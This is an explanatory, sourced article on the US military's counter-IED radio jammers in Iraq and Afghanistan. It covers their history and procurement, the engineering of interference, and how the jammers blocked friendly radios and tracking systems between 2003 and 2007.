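# Counter-IED jammers that blocked friendly military communications

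## Radio-controlled bombs and the jammers bought against them

A counter-IED jammer is a radio transmitter that keeps a bomb from receiving the signal that would set it off. IED stands for improvised explosive device, a homemade bomb that attackers often plant at a roadside. The United States sent jammers to Afghanistan in 2002, took a handful into Iraq in March 2003 and had bought more than 50,000 by 2011. The jammers stopped some bombs, but they also blocked coalition radios, the satellite links that showed commanders where their own vehicles were, the control links of drones and bomb-disposal robots, and sometimes other jammers. The military term for such interference with one's own side is "electronic fratricide."

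The Pentagon classified what the jammers could do and the tactics for using them, so the public record is uneven. Most of the detail on the early models comes from two long press histories, Rick Atkinson's series "Left of Boom" in the *Washington Post* (2007) and Noah Shachtman's "The Secret History of Iraq's Invisible War" in *Wired* (2011). Congressional researchers and auditors are better sources on money and dates.

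### How a radio-controlled bomb works

In *Improvised Explosive Devices (IEDs) in Iraq*, a report for the Congressional Research Service, Wilson (2006) attributed about half of all American combat casualties in Iraq, dead and wounded, to IEDs. The U.S. Army's *Rethinking IED Strategies* divides an IED into an arming system, a firing system, an initiator and the explosive. In a radio-controlled bomb, the firing system includes a radio receiver. The attacker watches the road and sends a signal when a vehicle draws level with the bomb. The receiver picks up the signal and closes a circuit, which fires the initiator and sets off the main charge.

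A radio trigger lets an attacker choose when to detonate a roadside bomb from a rooftop or a parked car, with no wire leading back to him. With older triggers, he has to give up one of these advantages. A pressure switch, such as the rubber hose Wilson mentions that a vehicle runs over, needs nobody nearby, but it sets off the bomb under whoever comes along, soldier or civilian. A wire lets the attacker pick the target, but its length limits how far away he can be, and soldiers who find one end can follow it to the other.

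The triggers were ordinary devices. Wilson lists cell phones, garage door openers and children's remote-control toys, and adds satellite phones and long-range cordless telephones when he describes what the jammers had to block. Different kinds of devices use different parts of the radio spectrum, so a jammer that covers one kind may not affect another. Wilson reported experts' warnings that a jammer set to the wrong frequency range does not stop the bomb. The Army's article describes trigger signals as indistinguishable from the mass of harmless transmissions around them, which in a city includes phone calls and signals from garage door openers.

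### Active and reactive jammers

A jammer puts enough radio energy into a bomb's receiver to keep it from picking out the trigger signal. In *More on Warlocks Tricks* (2004), an Army official compares the result to a cell phone call that never connects. He also speaks loosely of "intercepting" the trigger signal, which still reaches the bomb along with the jammer's noise.

Engineers distinguish two jammer designs. An active jammer transmits constantly on chosen frequencies, whether or not a bomb is nearby. Its operators only have to guess which frequencies an attacker will use, and there is no reaction delay because the jammer is already transmitting when he presses the button. However, it must constantly divide its power among all the chosen frequencies, and it interferes with anyone else trying to use them.

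A reactive jammer has a receiver as well as a transmitter. It scans the spectrum and transmits only when it detects a signal that its programming classes as a threat, which lets it concentrate its power on that signal. This is technically harder because the jammer has to distinguish a trigger signal from harmless traffic before the bomb's receiver has finished reading the command. If it misclassifies a signal, it either fails to block a trigger or jams a telephone or a friendly transmitter.

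In US doctrine, listening for an enemy's transmissions is "electronic warfare support", jamming them is "electronic attack", and shielding one's own side is "electronic protection" (Hoehn, 2019, *Ground Electronic Warfare*, another Congressional Research Service report). Hoehn classes many counter-IED jammers as both attack and protection, since they attack a radio link to protect the people driving past.

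Soldiers needed to know how far a jammer's protection reached. They called the protected area a "bubble". *Warlocks Magic Everywhere* (2006), a reporter's account from Iraq, describes a patrol leader, First Lieutenant Derek Austin, who put the vehicle with the jammer in the middle of his three-vehicle patrol so that all three fitted inside the bubble. Asked whether the device worked, he answered, "We think it works." His evidence was that one bomb had exploded just after the bubble moved past it, perhaps because an insurgent had been pressing his button the whole time. Patrols rarely had better evidence, because when nothing exploded they could not tell whether the jammer had blocked a bomb or there had been no bomb.

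### From Acorn to the CVRJ

Shachtman's history starts with Acorn, a jammer that the US military sent to Afghanistan in late 2002, after fighters there had begun to use radio-controlled bombs. For Iraq, the Army turned to Shortstop, a device it already owned for protecting troops from artillery and mortar shells with proximity fuzes. Such a fuze sends out a radio signal, measures the reflection from the ground and bursts the shell at a set height. Shortstop sent back a false reflection that made the ground seem close, so the fuze set off the shell while it was still too high to do much harm.

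Engineers adapted Shortstop to block bomb triggers, and the Army named the result Warlock Green. Defense Industry Daily, a trade publication, identifies the American electronics firm EDO as the maker of both. Warlock Green only had to keep a bomb from receiving the command to detonate, whereas Shortstop had to cause a detonation. Five Warlock Greens went into Iraq with the invasion force in March 2003, by Shachtman's count, and about 100 jammers were there by midsummer. Well over 100,000 American troops were in the country at that point.

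Warlock Red followed, and by November 2004 the Army was using it alongside the earlier jammer because they covered different frequency bands. Both ran on vehicle power. The earliest sets filled most of a Humvee, and the Army later replaced them with a compact version. Warlock Blue was small enough for a soldier to wear on his vest, which gave troops on foot some protection of their own.

The Warlocks were one of several lines of jammers. In the summer of 2004 the Army also ordered 845 Warlock-S jammers, each about the size of a breadbox, from TMC Design. According to *Buying Regs Gumming Up IED Fight* (2005), these appear to have been a different design despite the name. Marines trained on another vehicle-mounted jammer, the IED Countermeasures Equipment (ICE), which Wilson lists next to Warlock. Special operations forces bought their own models. In July 2005 the Pentagon moved $3.5 million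 to buy 50 wearable jammers that packed existing technology into a vest. By early 2006, according to the press histories, US forces were using 14 types of jammer.

The number of designs mattered more for what came later than the number of individual sets. The fourteen designs came from different makers and were bought by different buyers. Each had its own pattern of transmission on the same roads, and a unit could meet any of them when it joined a convoy or crossed into another unit's area.

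The next generation of jammers was more selective and, in time, more uniform. The Army's Duke replaced Warlock Green. According to the Wilson Quarterly's *Calming the IED Storm*, a summary of Shachtman's history, Duke detected and jammed bomb signals far more specifically than its predecessors could, which is the strength of a reactive design. The Marine Corps fielded a vehicle jammer called Chameleon. Then came the CVRJ, a vehicle receiver and jammer from EDO, which the larger contractor ITT bought in 2007. By then the Pentagon called all such jammers counter radio-controlled IED electronic warfare, or CREW, which is what the "C" in CVRJ stands for. Defense Industry Daily reported that ITT was under contract for up to 25,000 sets of the generation known as CREW 2.1, with a potential value above $1.7 billion. It tied the demand to the new mine-resistant trucks the Pentagon was buying in the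 same years, each of which needed a jammer.

Even with better electronics, forces still needed several kinds of jammer at once. A vehicle jammer draws power from the engine and can transmit strongly, as Hoehn explains, but it cannot follow a patrol into a building or down an alley. A backpack model such as Thor can, but it protects a smaller area and runs on heavy batteries that someone has to carry. A force that both drives and walks therefore takes both kinds, often within range of each other. The third version of Duke was still among the Army's main counter-IED systems in 2019, and the Army had by then built a variant into a truck for jamming enemy communications.

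### The task force, JIEDDO and urgent fielding

The Army formed a small IED task force in late 2003, and in 2004 the Pentagon expanded it into the Joint IED Task Force, which served all the armed services. According to the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress, the Joint IED Defeat Task Force followed in June 2005, and several parts of the Pentagon had been running their own counter-bomb efforts before then.

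On 18 January 2006 the deputy defense secretary, Gordon England, set up the Joint IED Defeat Organization (JIEDDO) in its place, directed by Montgomery Meigs, a retired Army general. According to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which later took over its work, JIEDDO was under the deputy secretary's direct authority, and its mission was to "lead, advocate, coordinate" everything the Pentagon did against IEDs so that troops' urgent needs were met sooner. Much of JIEDDO's influence came from its money. In October 2009 the GAO described one of its primary roles as funding the services and other agencies to develop and field solutions rapidly. The services still owned and used most of the equipment. JIEDDO kept its name until July 2015, when the Pentagon turned it into an agency with a wider brief (Cronk, 2015, *New DoD Agency Focuses on Improvised Threats*).

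Most of the jammers reached the troops by urgent fielding, a fast route that shortens or skips the usual tests. A military radio device normally goes through a written requirement, a competition between suppliers, laboratory and field trials and a place in the annual budget, which takes years. With bombs killing soldiers every week, the Pentagon looked for ways round nearly all of these steps. According to Wilson, on 30 April 2005 Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld granted the Army "rapid acquisition authority" for a jammer that a soldier could carry, which let it set aside the normal process and choose a manufacturer within 15 days. A separate programme, the Rapid Fielding Initiative, reportedly cut the time for some purchases to weeks or days.

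Funding for the jammers was also expedited. Wilson noted that jammers had usually lacked a regular line in the defence budget, and their buyers depended on money that Congress added or the Pentagon shifted from other accounts. On 24 May 2005, for instance, Congress approved a transfer of $129.7 million from a fund for the Iraq war, partly for Warlocks that covered several bands.

The Army's Warlock budget was $4.7 million until December 2004, when the service added $42 million. *Army Snaps Up Jammers* reported that in March 2005 General Richard Cody, the Army's vice chief of staff, announced that the Army was buying more than 8,000 jammers, but warned that they were "no silver bullet". That was about 80 times the 100 or so jammers of midsummer 2003.

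### What the jammers cost

Shachtman put the total by 2011 at more than 50,000 jammers and over $17 billion. The number of jammers is plausible, given an order for 8,000 in 2005 and a later contract for up to 25,000, but the dollar figure is hard to reconcile with the official record.

JIEDDO and its predecessors had reportedly spent $378 million on jammers between 2003 and early 2006, according to Wilson. By November 2008 JIEDDO's spending on them had passed $2.3 billion, according to *House Questions Joint IED Success Claims* (2008), an article on a congressional inquiry. The GAO counted a little over $18 billion that JIEDDO received from fiscal year 2006 through 2011 for all its work, including training, intelligence and detection equipment. If jammers alone had cost $17 billion, they would have used almost all of that money, or the Army, Navy and Marine Corps would have had to spend a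 very large amount from their own budgets. The services did spend some of their own money, which the GAO's total excludes, but none of these official accounts shows anything near the amount needed to reach $17 billion.

Unit prices also suggest that $17 billion is too high a figure for the jammers alone. It would mean $340,000 for each of 50,000 sets. The CREW 2.1 jammers cost about $68,000 each if the contract is taken at its full size, and the wearable jammers of July 2005 cost $70,000 each. At those prices, 50,000 jammers would cost roughly $3.5 billion. Research, upgrades, spare parts and technicians would add to that, perhaps a good deal, but probably not enough to explain a fivefold difference. Most likely, the $17 billion is close to JIEDDO's budget for all purposes and came to be attributed to its best-known product.

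An exact figure may not exist. The Center for Public Integrity's investigation *JIEDDO the Manhattan Project That Bombed*, which drew heavily on GAO findings, reported that officials had misstated the cost of expensive projects and had not kept the data needed to determine which purchases worked.

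## How a jammer blocks a friendly radio

A bomb's receiver and a soldier's radio pick up signals in the same way, so a jammer that blocks a command to the bomb can also block a voice message to the soldier. Whether a radio fails depends on how strong the wanted signal is at its antenna compared with everything else arriving there.

### The signal-to-interference ratio

Every receiver contends with noise, some of it from outside and some from heat in its own circuits. Other transmitters add interference. The receiver can recover a message only if the wanted signal exceeds the noise and the interference together by some margin:

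S / (N + I) ≥ required margin

Here S is the power of the wanted signal, N the noise and I the interference. The Electronic Communications Committee (ECC), a body of European radio regulators, defines the left-hand side as the signal-to-interference-plus-noise ratio in *Evaluation of receiver parameters and the future role of receiver characteristics* (2020). Close to a jammer, interference is usually so much stronger than noise that engineers can drop N and use the signal-to-interference ratio, S/I.

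Engineers state such ratios in decibels (dB). Ten decibels mean a factor of ten, 20 dB a factor of 100, and −10 dB a tenth. The margin varies with the radio. *A24.2.1 Victim link characteristics*, from ECO, the office that supports the European regulators, assumes 21 dB, a factor of about 126, for one common type of narrow-channel FM voice radio. *RF Interference Cancellation*, by Nightingale, Capps and colleagues at the defence firm Cobham, uses 10 dB in its calculations for military vehicles.

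Digital radios fail in steps because some services tolerate fewer errors than others. *Tactical Consequences of Radio Spectrum Out-of-Band Properties*, by Stenumgaard, Fors and colleagues at the Swedish Defence Research Agency, gives typical limits of one wrong bit in 100 for voice and one in 10 million for demanding data services, so interference can stop a data link while people can still talk over the same radio. The researchers consider a gradual loss harder to deal with than a dead link, because an operator notices silence at once but may not notice that his range has shrunk. The interference also lets enemy jammers disrupt the radio from farther away.

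### The near-far effect

In free space, received power falls with the square of distance, so at twice the distance a receiver gets a quarter of the power. Near the ground, hills, buildings and reflections usually make power fall faster. A weak transmitter close to a receiver can therefore drown out a strong one far away, which engineers call the near-far effect.

An example with invented values shows how large the effect is. A friendly radio transmits 50 W from 5 km away. A jammer is 3 m from the receiver. It transmits mainly on other frequencies, but 1 mW, a thousandth of a watt, spills into the channel that the receiver is using. With equal antennas and free space in both directions, the ratio is

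S/I = (50 / 0.001) × (3 / 5000)² ≈ 0.018

The friendly radio has 50,000 times the power, but it is also 1,667 times as far away, and the square of that distance ratio weakens its signal by a factor of about 2.8 million relative to the interference. Its signal therefore arrives with less than 2 percent of the interference's power, or about 17 dB below it. If the receiver needs the signal to be 10 dB above the interference, the signal is about 27 dB too weak.

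The table shows how much each of the four values would have to change to reach that margin if the other three stayed the same.

| Value changed | In the example | Needed for a 10 dB margin |
|---|---|---|
| Power of the friendly radio | 50 W | about 28,000 W |
| Distance to the friendly radio | 5 km | about 210 m |
| Distance to the jammer | 3 m | about 71 m |
| Jammer power in the channel | 1 mW | about 0.002 mW |

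More transmitter power would not solve the problem. The range of about 210 m comes from invented numbers, but Nightingale and colleagues report similarly short ranges in field measurements, where noise from ordinary radios, with no jammer involved, cut the range between vehicles to a few hundred metres in some cases.

The formula is only approximate at 3 m because it leaves out some of the ways that antennas so close together affect each other. Engineers who fit out vehicles measure how much power passes between two antennas instead of calculating it.

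### Four routes of interference

A jammer blocks a friendly radio most directly by transmitting on the frequency the radio is using. A jammer that covers the many frequencies used by bomb triggers can easily cover some that friendly forces use. The receiver's filters can't remove this interference because they are designed to let that frequency through. If the jammer in the example put 1 W into the channel instead of 1 mW, the ratio would drop by another 30 dB, to −47 dB.

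A jammer can block a radio even when it stays off the radio's frequency, because every transmitter also emits weak noise on nearby frequencies. For typical modern military radios, Nightingale and colleagues put this noise at 80 dB below the main signal, a hundred-millionth of its power, in a single channel 1 MHz or more away. On a vehicle, the loss between two antennas can be as low as 13 dB, so a twentieth of the transmitted power enters the neighboring radio. By their figures, the noise from a 50 W transmitter then raises the weakest usable signal from about a trillionth of a watt to a quarter of a millionth of a watt, a factor of 250,000. No filter in the receiver can remove this noise, because it lies inside the wanted channel.

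The receiver also picks up some of what is transmitted in neighbouring channels. MITRE's *Receiver Interference Immunity* (2025), a study for the US government, explains that real filters weaken these signals by only a finite amount. In a filing on receiver performance, NTIA (2022), the agency that manages the federal government's use of spectrum, lists a standard of 60 dB for certain mobile sets. Suppose the jammer transmits 10 W in the next channel, again from 3 m. The wanted signal then reaches the antenna 57 dB weaker than the jamming. A 60 dB filter would leave the wanted signal about 3 dB stronger than the jamming, still 7 dB short of the margin. The ECC points out that a cleaner transmitter brings no improvement if the receiver cannot reject signals in neighbouring channels.

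A jammer can overload a receiver even when it transmits many channels away. The receiver's first stages admit a whole band of frequencies. The sharp filter that picks out one channel comes later, after the circuit has shifted the signal to a lower frequency, where sharp filters are easier to build. The first amplifier is designed for extremely weak signals, so a strong signal anywhere in the band drives it to its limit. Its output then no longer follows its input, and the weak signal is lost. According to Nightingale and colleagues, noticeable trouble starts between about 0.3 and 1 mW at the receiver's input. Their 50 W transmitter can deliver 2.5 W there, at least 2,500 times as much, and in some cases such power permanently damages the receiver.

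The fourth route is intermodulation. When two strong signals meet in a circuit whose output is not proportional to its input, such as an overloaded amplifier, they produce new signals at other frequencies. The most troublesome of these usually lie at twice one frequency minus the other. If the channels in a band are numbered in order, transmitters on channels 100 and 110 create false signals on channels 90 and 120. An active jammer working on 20 frequencies at once could create up to 380 such signals on its own, and more in combination with nearby radios. Interference can therefore occur even when a frequency plan gives every transmitter its own channel.

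### Separation, filters and taking turns

Engineers call interference between equipment at one site or on one vehicle "cosite interference". The easiest remedy is to move the antennas apart, but GlobalSpec's *Robust Engineering* notes that this is of limited use on a vehicle or at a command post, where space is tight. In the example, moving the antennas from 3 m to 6 m apart gains only 6 dB of the missing 27 dB. Gaining the rest takes a separation of 71 m, which means putting the radio and the jammer in different vehicles. At that distance, the jammer may no longer protect the crew of the vehicle with the radio.

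A filter on the jammer's output can do more. If it cut the spill by 30 dB, the ratio in the example would rise to about 13 dB, enough for a 10 dB margin but not for ECO's 21 dB. Such a filter also reduces protection, because keeping the jammer's energy out of a friendly channel leaves a gap in the jammer's coverage, and a bomb whose receiver worked in that gap could still receive its command. Dealing with overload requires another filter, at the radio's input, which slightly weakens the wanted signal too. Boland's *Breakthrough Continues Comms When Jamming IEDs* describes a later US Army system that put hardware on both the jammer and the radio. Its developers tested it with one family of radios.

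Better filters tend to be larger, heavier and more expensive, and a crowded truck has little room for them. In January 2007 the Naval Sea Systems Command, which managed the joint jammer programme, asked industry for a device that would let jammers and radios work side by side. According to Route Fifty's *Counter-IED systems jam tactical comms in Iraq* (2007), the device had to weigh no more than five pounds and protect several kinds of voice radio, satellite links, vehicle tracking and GPS receivers.

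Engineers can also subtract the interference. A canceller samples the transmitter's output, inverts it, matches its strength to the interference picked up by the antenna, and feeds it into the receiver's cable, where the two offset each other. Because an ordinary radio channel is narrow, Nightingale and colleagues were able to reduce a transmitter's main signal by 58 dB and its noise in the receiver's channel by 40 dB in a laboratory test.

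A small error in the timing of the copy spoils the match over a wide band. The fraction of the signal left at the edge of the band is roughly π × B × τ, where B is the bandwidth and τ the timing error. For 60 dB of cancellation over a 25 kHz channel, the Cobham engineers found that the error must not exceed 12.7 billionths of a second. By the same formula, that error would limit cancellation of a 5 MHz signal to about 14 dB. Jammers often transmit over wide bands, so they are much harder to cancel than another radio. BAE Systems engineers working on jammers combined wideband cancellation with careful antenna placement, according to *Systems Approach to Ground Vehicle Electromagnetic Compatibility* (2010).

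Finally, the jammer and the radios can take turns transmitting. A silent jammer causes no interference, whereas a filter can't remove interference completely. But a bomb can also receive a signal during the pause. If the jammer is off for a tenth of every second, both the radio and the bomb can receive for that tenth. Automatic turn-taking also requires a shared clock, and every jammer within range has to pause together. A crew can instead switch the jammer off by hand to talk, but then it doesn't protect them during the conversation.

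### What frequency hopping can do

Military radios have defences against jamming, so some observers concluded that the interference was a minor problem. *Electronic Weapons* (2009), an article on the military news site StrategyPage, argued that it was "not as much of a problem as you might think" because US radios are designed to keep working when an enemy jams them.

The best-known of these defences is frequency hopping. The sending and receiving radios jump together from channel to channel, in an order that looks random to anyone without the key. Combat radios often make 50 to 500 jumps a second, according to *Electronic and Information Warfare* (Anderson, 2020), a chapter of a security engineering textbook. An enemy with fast equipment nearby may be able to follow the jumps. Otherwise, the enemy has to jam a large part of the band, which takes far more power.

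Suppose a jammer has 1 W of power and the radio hops over 1,000 channels. If the jammer puts all its power into one channel, it spoils one hop in a thousand, and error correction can repair the loss. If it spreads its power evenly, each channel gets 1 mW. At a receiver 500 m from the jammer, the signal from a 50 W radio 5 km away is still 500 times (27 dB) stronger than the jamming, so the message gets through.

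If the same jammer is 3 m from the receiver, however, the result is the same as in the first example. The ratio is −17 dB on all 1,000 channels, so the radio has no clear channel to jump to. Hopping makes the jammer spread its power, which weakens it by 30 dB on each channel, but moving it from 500 m to 3 m strengthens it by 44 dB at the receiver. Hopping does not prevent overload either, because the first stages of a hopping receiver have to admit every channel that it might jump to.

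Stenumgaard and colleagues found the same weakness in simulations without a jammer. They modelled three vehicles close together, each with a radio on a different network hopping over the same 2,320 channels. The transmitters met the US military's limits on stray emissions, but the radio in the middle vehicle still lost its link when its neighbours transmitted. Coordinating the hopping to keep the radios eight channels apart restored the link, but at only 6 percent of its normal range. Cleaner transmitters raised this to 25 percent, and the vehicles needed about 40 m between them to avoid the interference. Such coordination would not work against a jammer that covers the whole band, because it leaves no channels free.

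StrategyPage's argument therefore holds for a distant jammer or one that covers only a small share of the channels, but not for a wideband jammer in the same vehicle or the next one, which was the usual arrangement in a convoy. The operator's manual for SINCGARS, the Army's standard hopping radio, described hopping only as a way to "reduce the effects of jamming" and gave a table of corrective actions for when jamming got through (*TM 11-5820-890-10-3*). The Naval Sea Systems Command's 2007 request warned that jammers could cause "loss of all communications" in nearby tactical radios.

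### How radios blind a reactive jammer

According to the same request, active radios could also interfere with the jammers until they "become ineffective". Reactive jammers are vulnerable to this because they have to listen before they transmit.

*CREW Modeling of Effectiveness and Compatibility for Operational Test and Evaluation* (Sjoberg, Szymanski and colleagues, 2008) describes how the Naval Research Laboratory simulated active and reactive jammers. For an active jammer, the laboratory's software compared the jammer's signal with the attacker's at the bomb. For a reactive jammer, it also had to model the path from the attacker's transmitter to the jammer's own receiver, which is open to all four routes of interference.

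The near-far effect now works against the jammer, because its receiver has to detect the attacker's weak, distant transmitter while a strong friendly radio transmits from the roof nearby. The signal from a 50 W radio 3 m away arrives more than 200,000 times stronger than the signal from a 1 W handset 200 m away. The jammer's receiver is also harder to protect than an ordinary radio's. An ordinary radio is tuned to a known channel and can filter out most others, whereas the jammer has to search a wide range of frequencies. A strong friendly transmission can overload the receiver's first amplifier, hide the trigger signal under noise or create false signals that the jammer then wastes power jamming.

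A reactive jammer's own transmissions can also keep its receiver from detecting a threat. Anderson writes that tanks, ships and aircraft carrying both jammers and warning receivers usually solve this by switching off the jammer at random moments for a short "look-through" period. If a friendly radio is transmitting during the pause, the receiver may still miss the threat. The radio can therefore transmit only when the jammer isn't searching and receive only when the jammer isn't transmitting.

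Soldiers who lose contact with the next vehicle know that something is wrong, but they may have no sign that a jammer has missed a trigger signal until the bomb explodes.

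## Warlock and convoy radios in Iraq, 2003–2006

On American convoys in Iraq, jammers cut off radios, and radios weakened jammers. Most of the recorded complaints date from the winter of 2004–05 or later, because few vehicles carried a jammer before then. *U.S. forces in Iraq lack bomb jammers* (Nextgov, December 2004) reported that troops had only a small number, although the Army had signed three contracts worth $61.1 million with EDO within a year. A hand-built Warlock Green cost about $100,000, according to *There was a two-year learning curve* (Atkinson, 2007), the second part of a *Washington Post* series. At that price, the contracts would have paid for about 600 sets.

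In January 2005 the Army ordered 1,440 more Warlocks, half of them Green and half Red. By that summer the Pentagon was reporting 4,200 portable jammers in Iraq, and by the spring of 2006 hundreds more were arriving every month.

### What the crews lost

A Humvee crew on patrol used voice radio to talk to the other vehicles and headquarters, and to call for medics or air support. A GPS receiver gave the crew its position, and Blue Force Tracker sent it to commanders by satellite.

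Jammers interfered with all of these. Rear Admiral Arch Macy, who commanded the Naval Surface Warfare Center in Washington, told Atkinson that they had disrupted both VHF radios and Blue Force Tracker. He said this "was happening more than acceptable" and that the acceptable level was "almost zero."

By some accounts, crews also lost contact with the rest of their own convoy. Urgent Communications' *Army's jamming strategy blows up* lists the convoys' communications nets, the channels crews use to talk between vehicles, among the things the jammers disturbed. Cutting off the next vehicle takes much stronger interference than cutting off headquarters, because the next vehicle is close and its signal is strong. In the invented example of a jammer 3 m from a radio, 1 mW of spill left the radio a range of about 210 m, which would still reach much of a convoy. If the jammer put 1 W into the radio's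 own channel, the range would fall to less than 7 m. If a crew could not reach the Humvee behind it, the jammer was therefore probably transmitting on the crew's channel or overloading its receiver.

Government Executive's *Mixed Signals* (2007) reported that jammers disrupted Blue Force Tracker "to the point of complete loss". AFCEA's *Iraq Hones Army Electronic Warfare*, based largely on an interview with Colonel Laurie Moe Buckhout, head of the Army's electronic warfare division, similarly reported that the tracker and GPS stopped working while the jammers were on. The tracker uses GPS satellites some 20,000 km away to find the vehicle's position and a communications satellite to report it. A jammer on the vehicle's roof can drown out signals from either. The commander then sees an old position or none, which makes it harder to send help and easier to mistake the vehicle for an enemy's.

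There seems to be no public count of how often jammers interfered with friendly radios. Several of Atkinson's harshest witnesses were Navy officers, and the Navy took over coordination of all the jammers around the beginning of 2006, so they had some reason to stress how badly the Army had managed without them. But Army officials admitted the same faults. Stu Timerman, director of the Army's Spectrum Management Office, told Urgent Communications that a jammer's whole purpose was to cause havoc, "So we're reaping havoc." Since both services agree, there is no serious doubt that the interference happened.

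Units probably had very different experiences, because American forces used many types of jammer, on different vehicles and next to different radios. The reporter who rode with a patrol near Balad in February 2006 for *Warlocks Magic Everywhere* listed several drawbacks of Warlock: it did nothing against bombs triggered by wires or pressure switches, it interfered with small drones, and some soldiers suspected that the body-worn Blue caused cancer. He did not mention lost voice radio, and he thought that Warlock worked "just fine" for its purpose, but one patrol's experience is weak evidence about another's.

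### The Army's compatibility test

According to *Wired*, the Army tested Warlock for electromagnetic compatibility, the ability of devices to work near each other without harmful interference. Warlock Red stopped three common radio systems from communicating. The testers advised units to carry the jammer and the radios in separate vehicles.

The test reportedly took place in spring 2004, about a year after the first Warlock Greens went into Iraq, though that date still lacks a firm public source. According to Atkinson, the newer Warlock Red began arriving only in summer 2004. If both dates are right, the Army learned how Red affected its radios shortly before it began sending the model to Iraq in any number. It ordered another 720 Reds in January 2005.

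Engineers had designed Red against low-power triggers such as key fobs and wireless doorbells, which set off most radio-controlled bombs at the time. A commander could reasonably accept jammed radios in return for protection from these bombs, so the order does not prove that the Army ignored its testers. But the soldiers in the vehicle needed to know that they were giving up radio contact for this protection, and the testers' advice does not seem to have reached many of them.

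Atkinson's sources describe units that lacked basic guidance. Units with two jammers for a convoy of four Humvees did not know whether to put them on the first and last vehicles, the first two or the middle two, or how far apart to drive. A Navy captain said that troops used the jammers according to "rumors about what worked and what didn't". A former Marine commander recalled that his regiment knew only "that a box would show up that made the vehicles hotter".

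Putting the radio and jammer in separate vehicles was also only a partial remedy. In the invented example, moving the radio to a Humvee 20 m from the jammer raises the radio's range from 210 m to about 1.4 km, which is enough to talk within a convoy but not to reach a headquarters 5 km away. The crew travelling with the jammer gains no range, although the others depend on that crew to keep the jammer running.

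Drivers also had a reason not to leave a longer gap. On the patrol near Balad, the driver behind the Warlock vehicle followed it so closely that the reporter thought he was tailgating. The driver later said he was trying to stay inside the "bubble".

### "Either jam or talk"

An electrical engineer who had worked as a defence contractor in Iraq and Afghanistan told Atkinson that for patrol leaders "it was either jam or talk". A crew might be unable to report an ambush with the jammer on, but if they turned it off, an attacker could set off a bomb that it would have blocked.

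Crews tended to need the radio and the jammer at the same time. A crew that had just seen an explosion or spotted a suspicious object had to call somebody, and it was also more likely than usual to be near another bomb. Where one jammer covered several vehicles, a soldier who switched it off to make the call exposed all of them.

Commanders above the patrol faced a similar choice. Paige Atkins was director of the Defense Spectrum Organization, the Pentagon office that helps coordinate which forces use which frequencies. She told Government Executive that a commander in the field might have to decide between calling for air support by radio, operating a radar and using a jammer. "We have had some folks who have had to make that decision," she said.

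According to Atkinson's *If you don't go after the network* (2007), growing numbers of troops switched off their jammers to avoid the risk of disrupting their communications. General William Wallace, the head of the Army's Training and Doctrine Command, confirmed the practice in March 2007. He said that soldiers in Iraq had been turning jammers off to communicate until recently, when Navy specialists joined the battalions that needed help (Route Fifty, *Army can now jam IEDs without disrupting communications*, 2007). By his account, the practice lasted about two years after the complaints of the first winter.

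Some soldiers distrusted the jammers so much that they left them in their shipping containers. This was worse than switching them off, because a crew could switch a jammer back on before a dangerous stretch of road. A retired admiral who spoke to Atkinson blamed the people who had put soldiers in "a terrible position".

A rumour that jammers set bombs off added to the distrust caused by interference. The rumour was somewhat plausible, because American EA-6B Prowler aircraft were flying over roads in Iraq and Afghanistan and sending out radio signals to detonate bombs early. Atkinson reports the rumour but gives no case in which a vehicle's jammer set off a bomb.

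Soldiers also noticed every radio failure but, like the patrol near Balad, could seldom tell when a jammer had stopped a bomb. A crew that judged the jammer by its own experience would therefore tend to underrate it.

### The Navy's request of January 2007

The most explicit official statement is a request to industry in which the Naval Sea Systems Command warned that jammers could cause "loss of all communications" nearby and that radios could make jammers ineffective. According to Route Fifty, the warning applied to Afghanistan as well as Iraq.

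The request is good evidence because the command managed the equipment whose fault it described. The equipment it wanted to protect closely matches what soldiers and officers told reporters they had lost. It included Blue Force Tracker and a second vehicle-tracking system, the Movement Tracking System. However, the command wrote that jammers "can" cause a total loss, which describes the worst case and does not show how many patrols experienced it.

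Almost four years after the invasion, the command was still looking for equipment that would let crews jam and talk by radio at the same time. It was also still buying jammers, and had given BAE Systems a $79.5 million contract for 3,800 wearable sets the previous month.

### What is known about deaths

Interference could have killed soldiers if a jammer blocked a warning or a call for help, or if a bomb went off because a jammer was switched off or not working properly. Government Executive stated flatly that casualties resulted both from jammers that cancelled each other out and from the loss of communications, but it named no incident and gave no casualty figure.

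The most specific evidence comes from a senior officer in Baghdad, who told Atkinson that investigators of some fatal attacks had found that the bomb's trigger used a frequency "that could have been stopped by proper jamming". American forces had equipment able to block those frequencies. The officer did not say why it had not done so, and there were many possible reasons.

One problem was that the jammers' settings were updated slowly. In early 2006 an Army intelligence officer in Baghdad kept a list of the frequencies that insurgents used, and a Navy engineer compared it with what each of the 14 types of jammer could block. Specialists in the United States analysed the list and recommended new settings, which staff e-mailed to units across Iraq. The process took weeks, by which time insurgents were using other frequencies, so a jammer could fail to block a bomb's trigger signal even when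 it was switched on, in the right place and free of interference.

Macy said another cause was that soldiers would turn the jammers on "thinking they were protected when they weren't." The table lists the main possible causes and whether a death from each would count as harm from interference.

| Why the jammer did not stop the bomb | Evidence that this happened in Iraq | Harm from interference? |
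|---|---|---|
| No jammer was close enough | Nextgov reported a shortage in late 2004 | No |
| The crew had switched it off to talk | Route Fifty quotes Wallace on the practice | Yes, indirectly |
| The unit had left it in its container | Atkinson reports this of some soldiers | Only if interference caused the distrust |
| Its settings were out of date | Atkinson describes delays of weeks | No |
| The crew did not know how to use it | Macy, quoted by Atkinson | No |
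| A friendly radio had blinded it | The Navy warned that radios could do this | Yes, directly |

The officer's remark fits every row of the table. His phrase "proper jamming" slightly suggests mistakes in setting up and using the jammers, and Atkinson quotes him shortly after describing how troops switched them off, but neither detail is conclusive. Hindsight may also have made some of the deaths look more preventable than they were. Investigators knew which frequency the attacker had used, but the crew's jammer had to divide its power among many possible frequencies, and a setting that stopped one bomb might have failed to stop another.

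Jammers were scarce in the early years, which limits how many deaths their interference can have caused. Bombs killed more than 100 American soldiers in the first half of 2004, when most vehicles had no jammer. Around the start of 2005, Central Command, the headquarters running the war, wanted armour kits for 14,000 Humvees. The 4,200 jammers of summer 2005 would have equipped fewer than a third of them. The danger from interference was probably greatest between that summer and the spring of 2006, when many types of jammer were arriving and few units had anyone who understood them.

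When interference forced a crew to switch off its jammer to talk, the crew lost the jammer's protection. It was still in no more danger from radio-controlled bombs than a crew that had never received a jammer, unless it had taken a riskier route because it trusted the device. A crew that left its jammer on and lost its radio could no longer call for help, and in that respect was worse off than a crew without a jammer. None of these press accounts identifies a soldier who died because a message did not get through.

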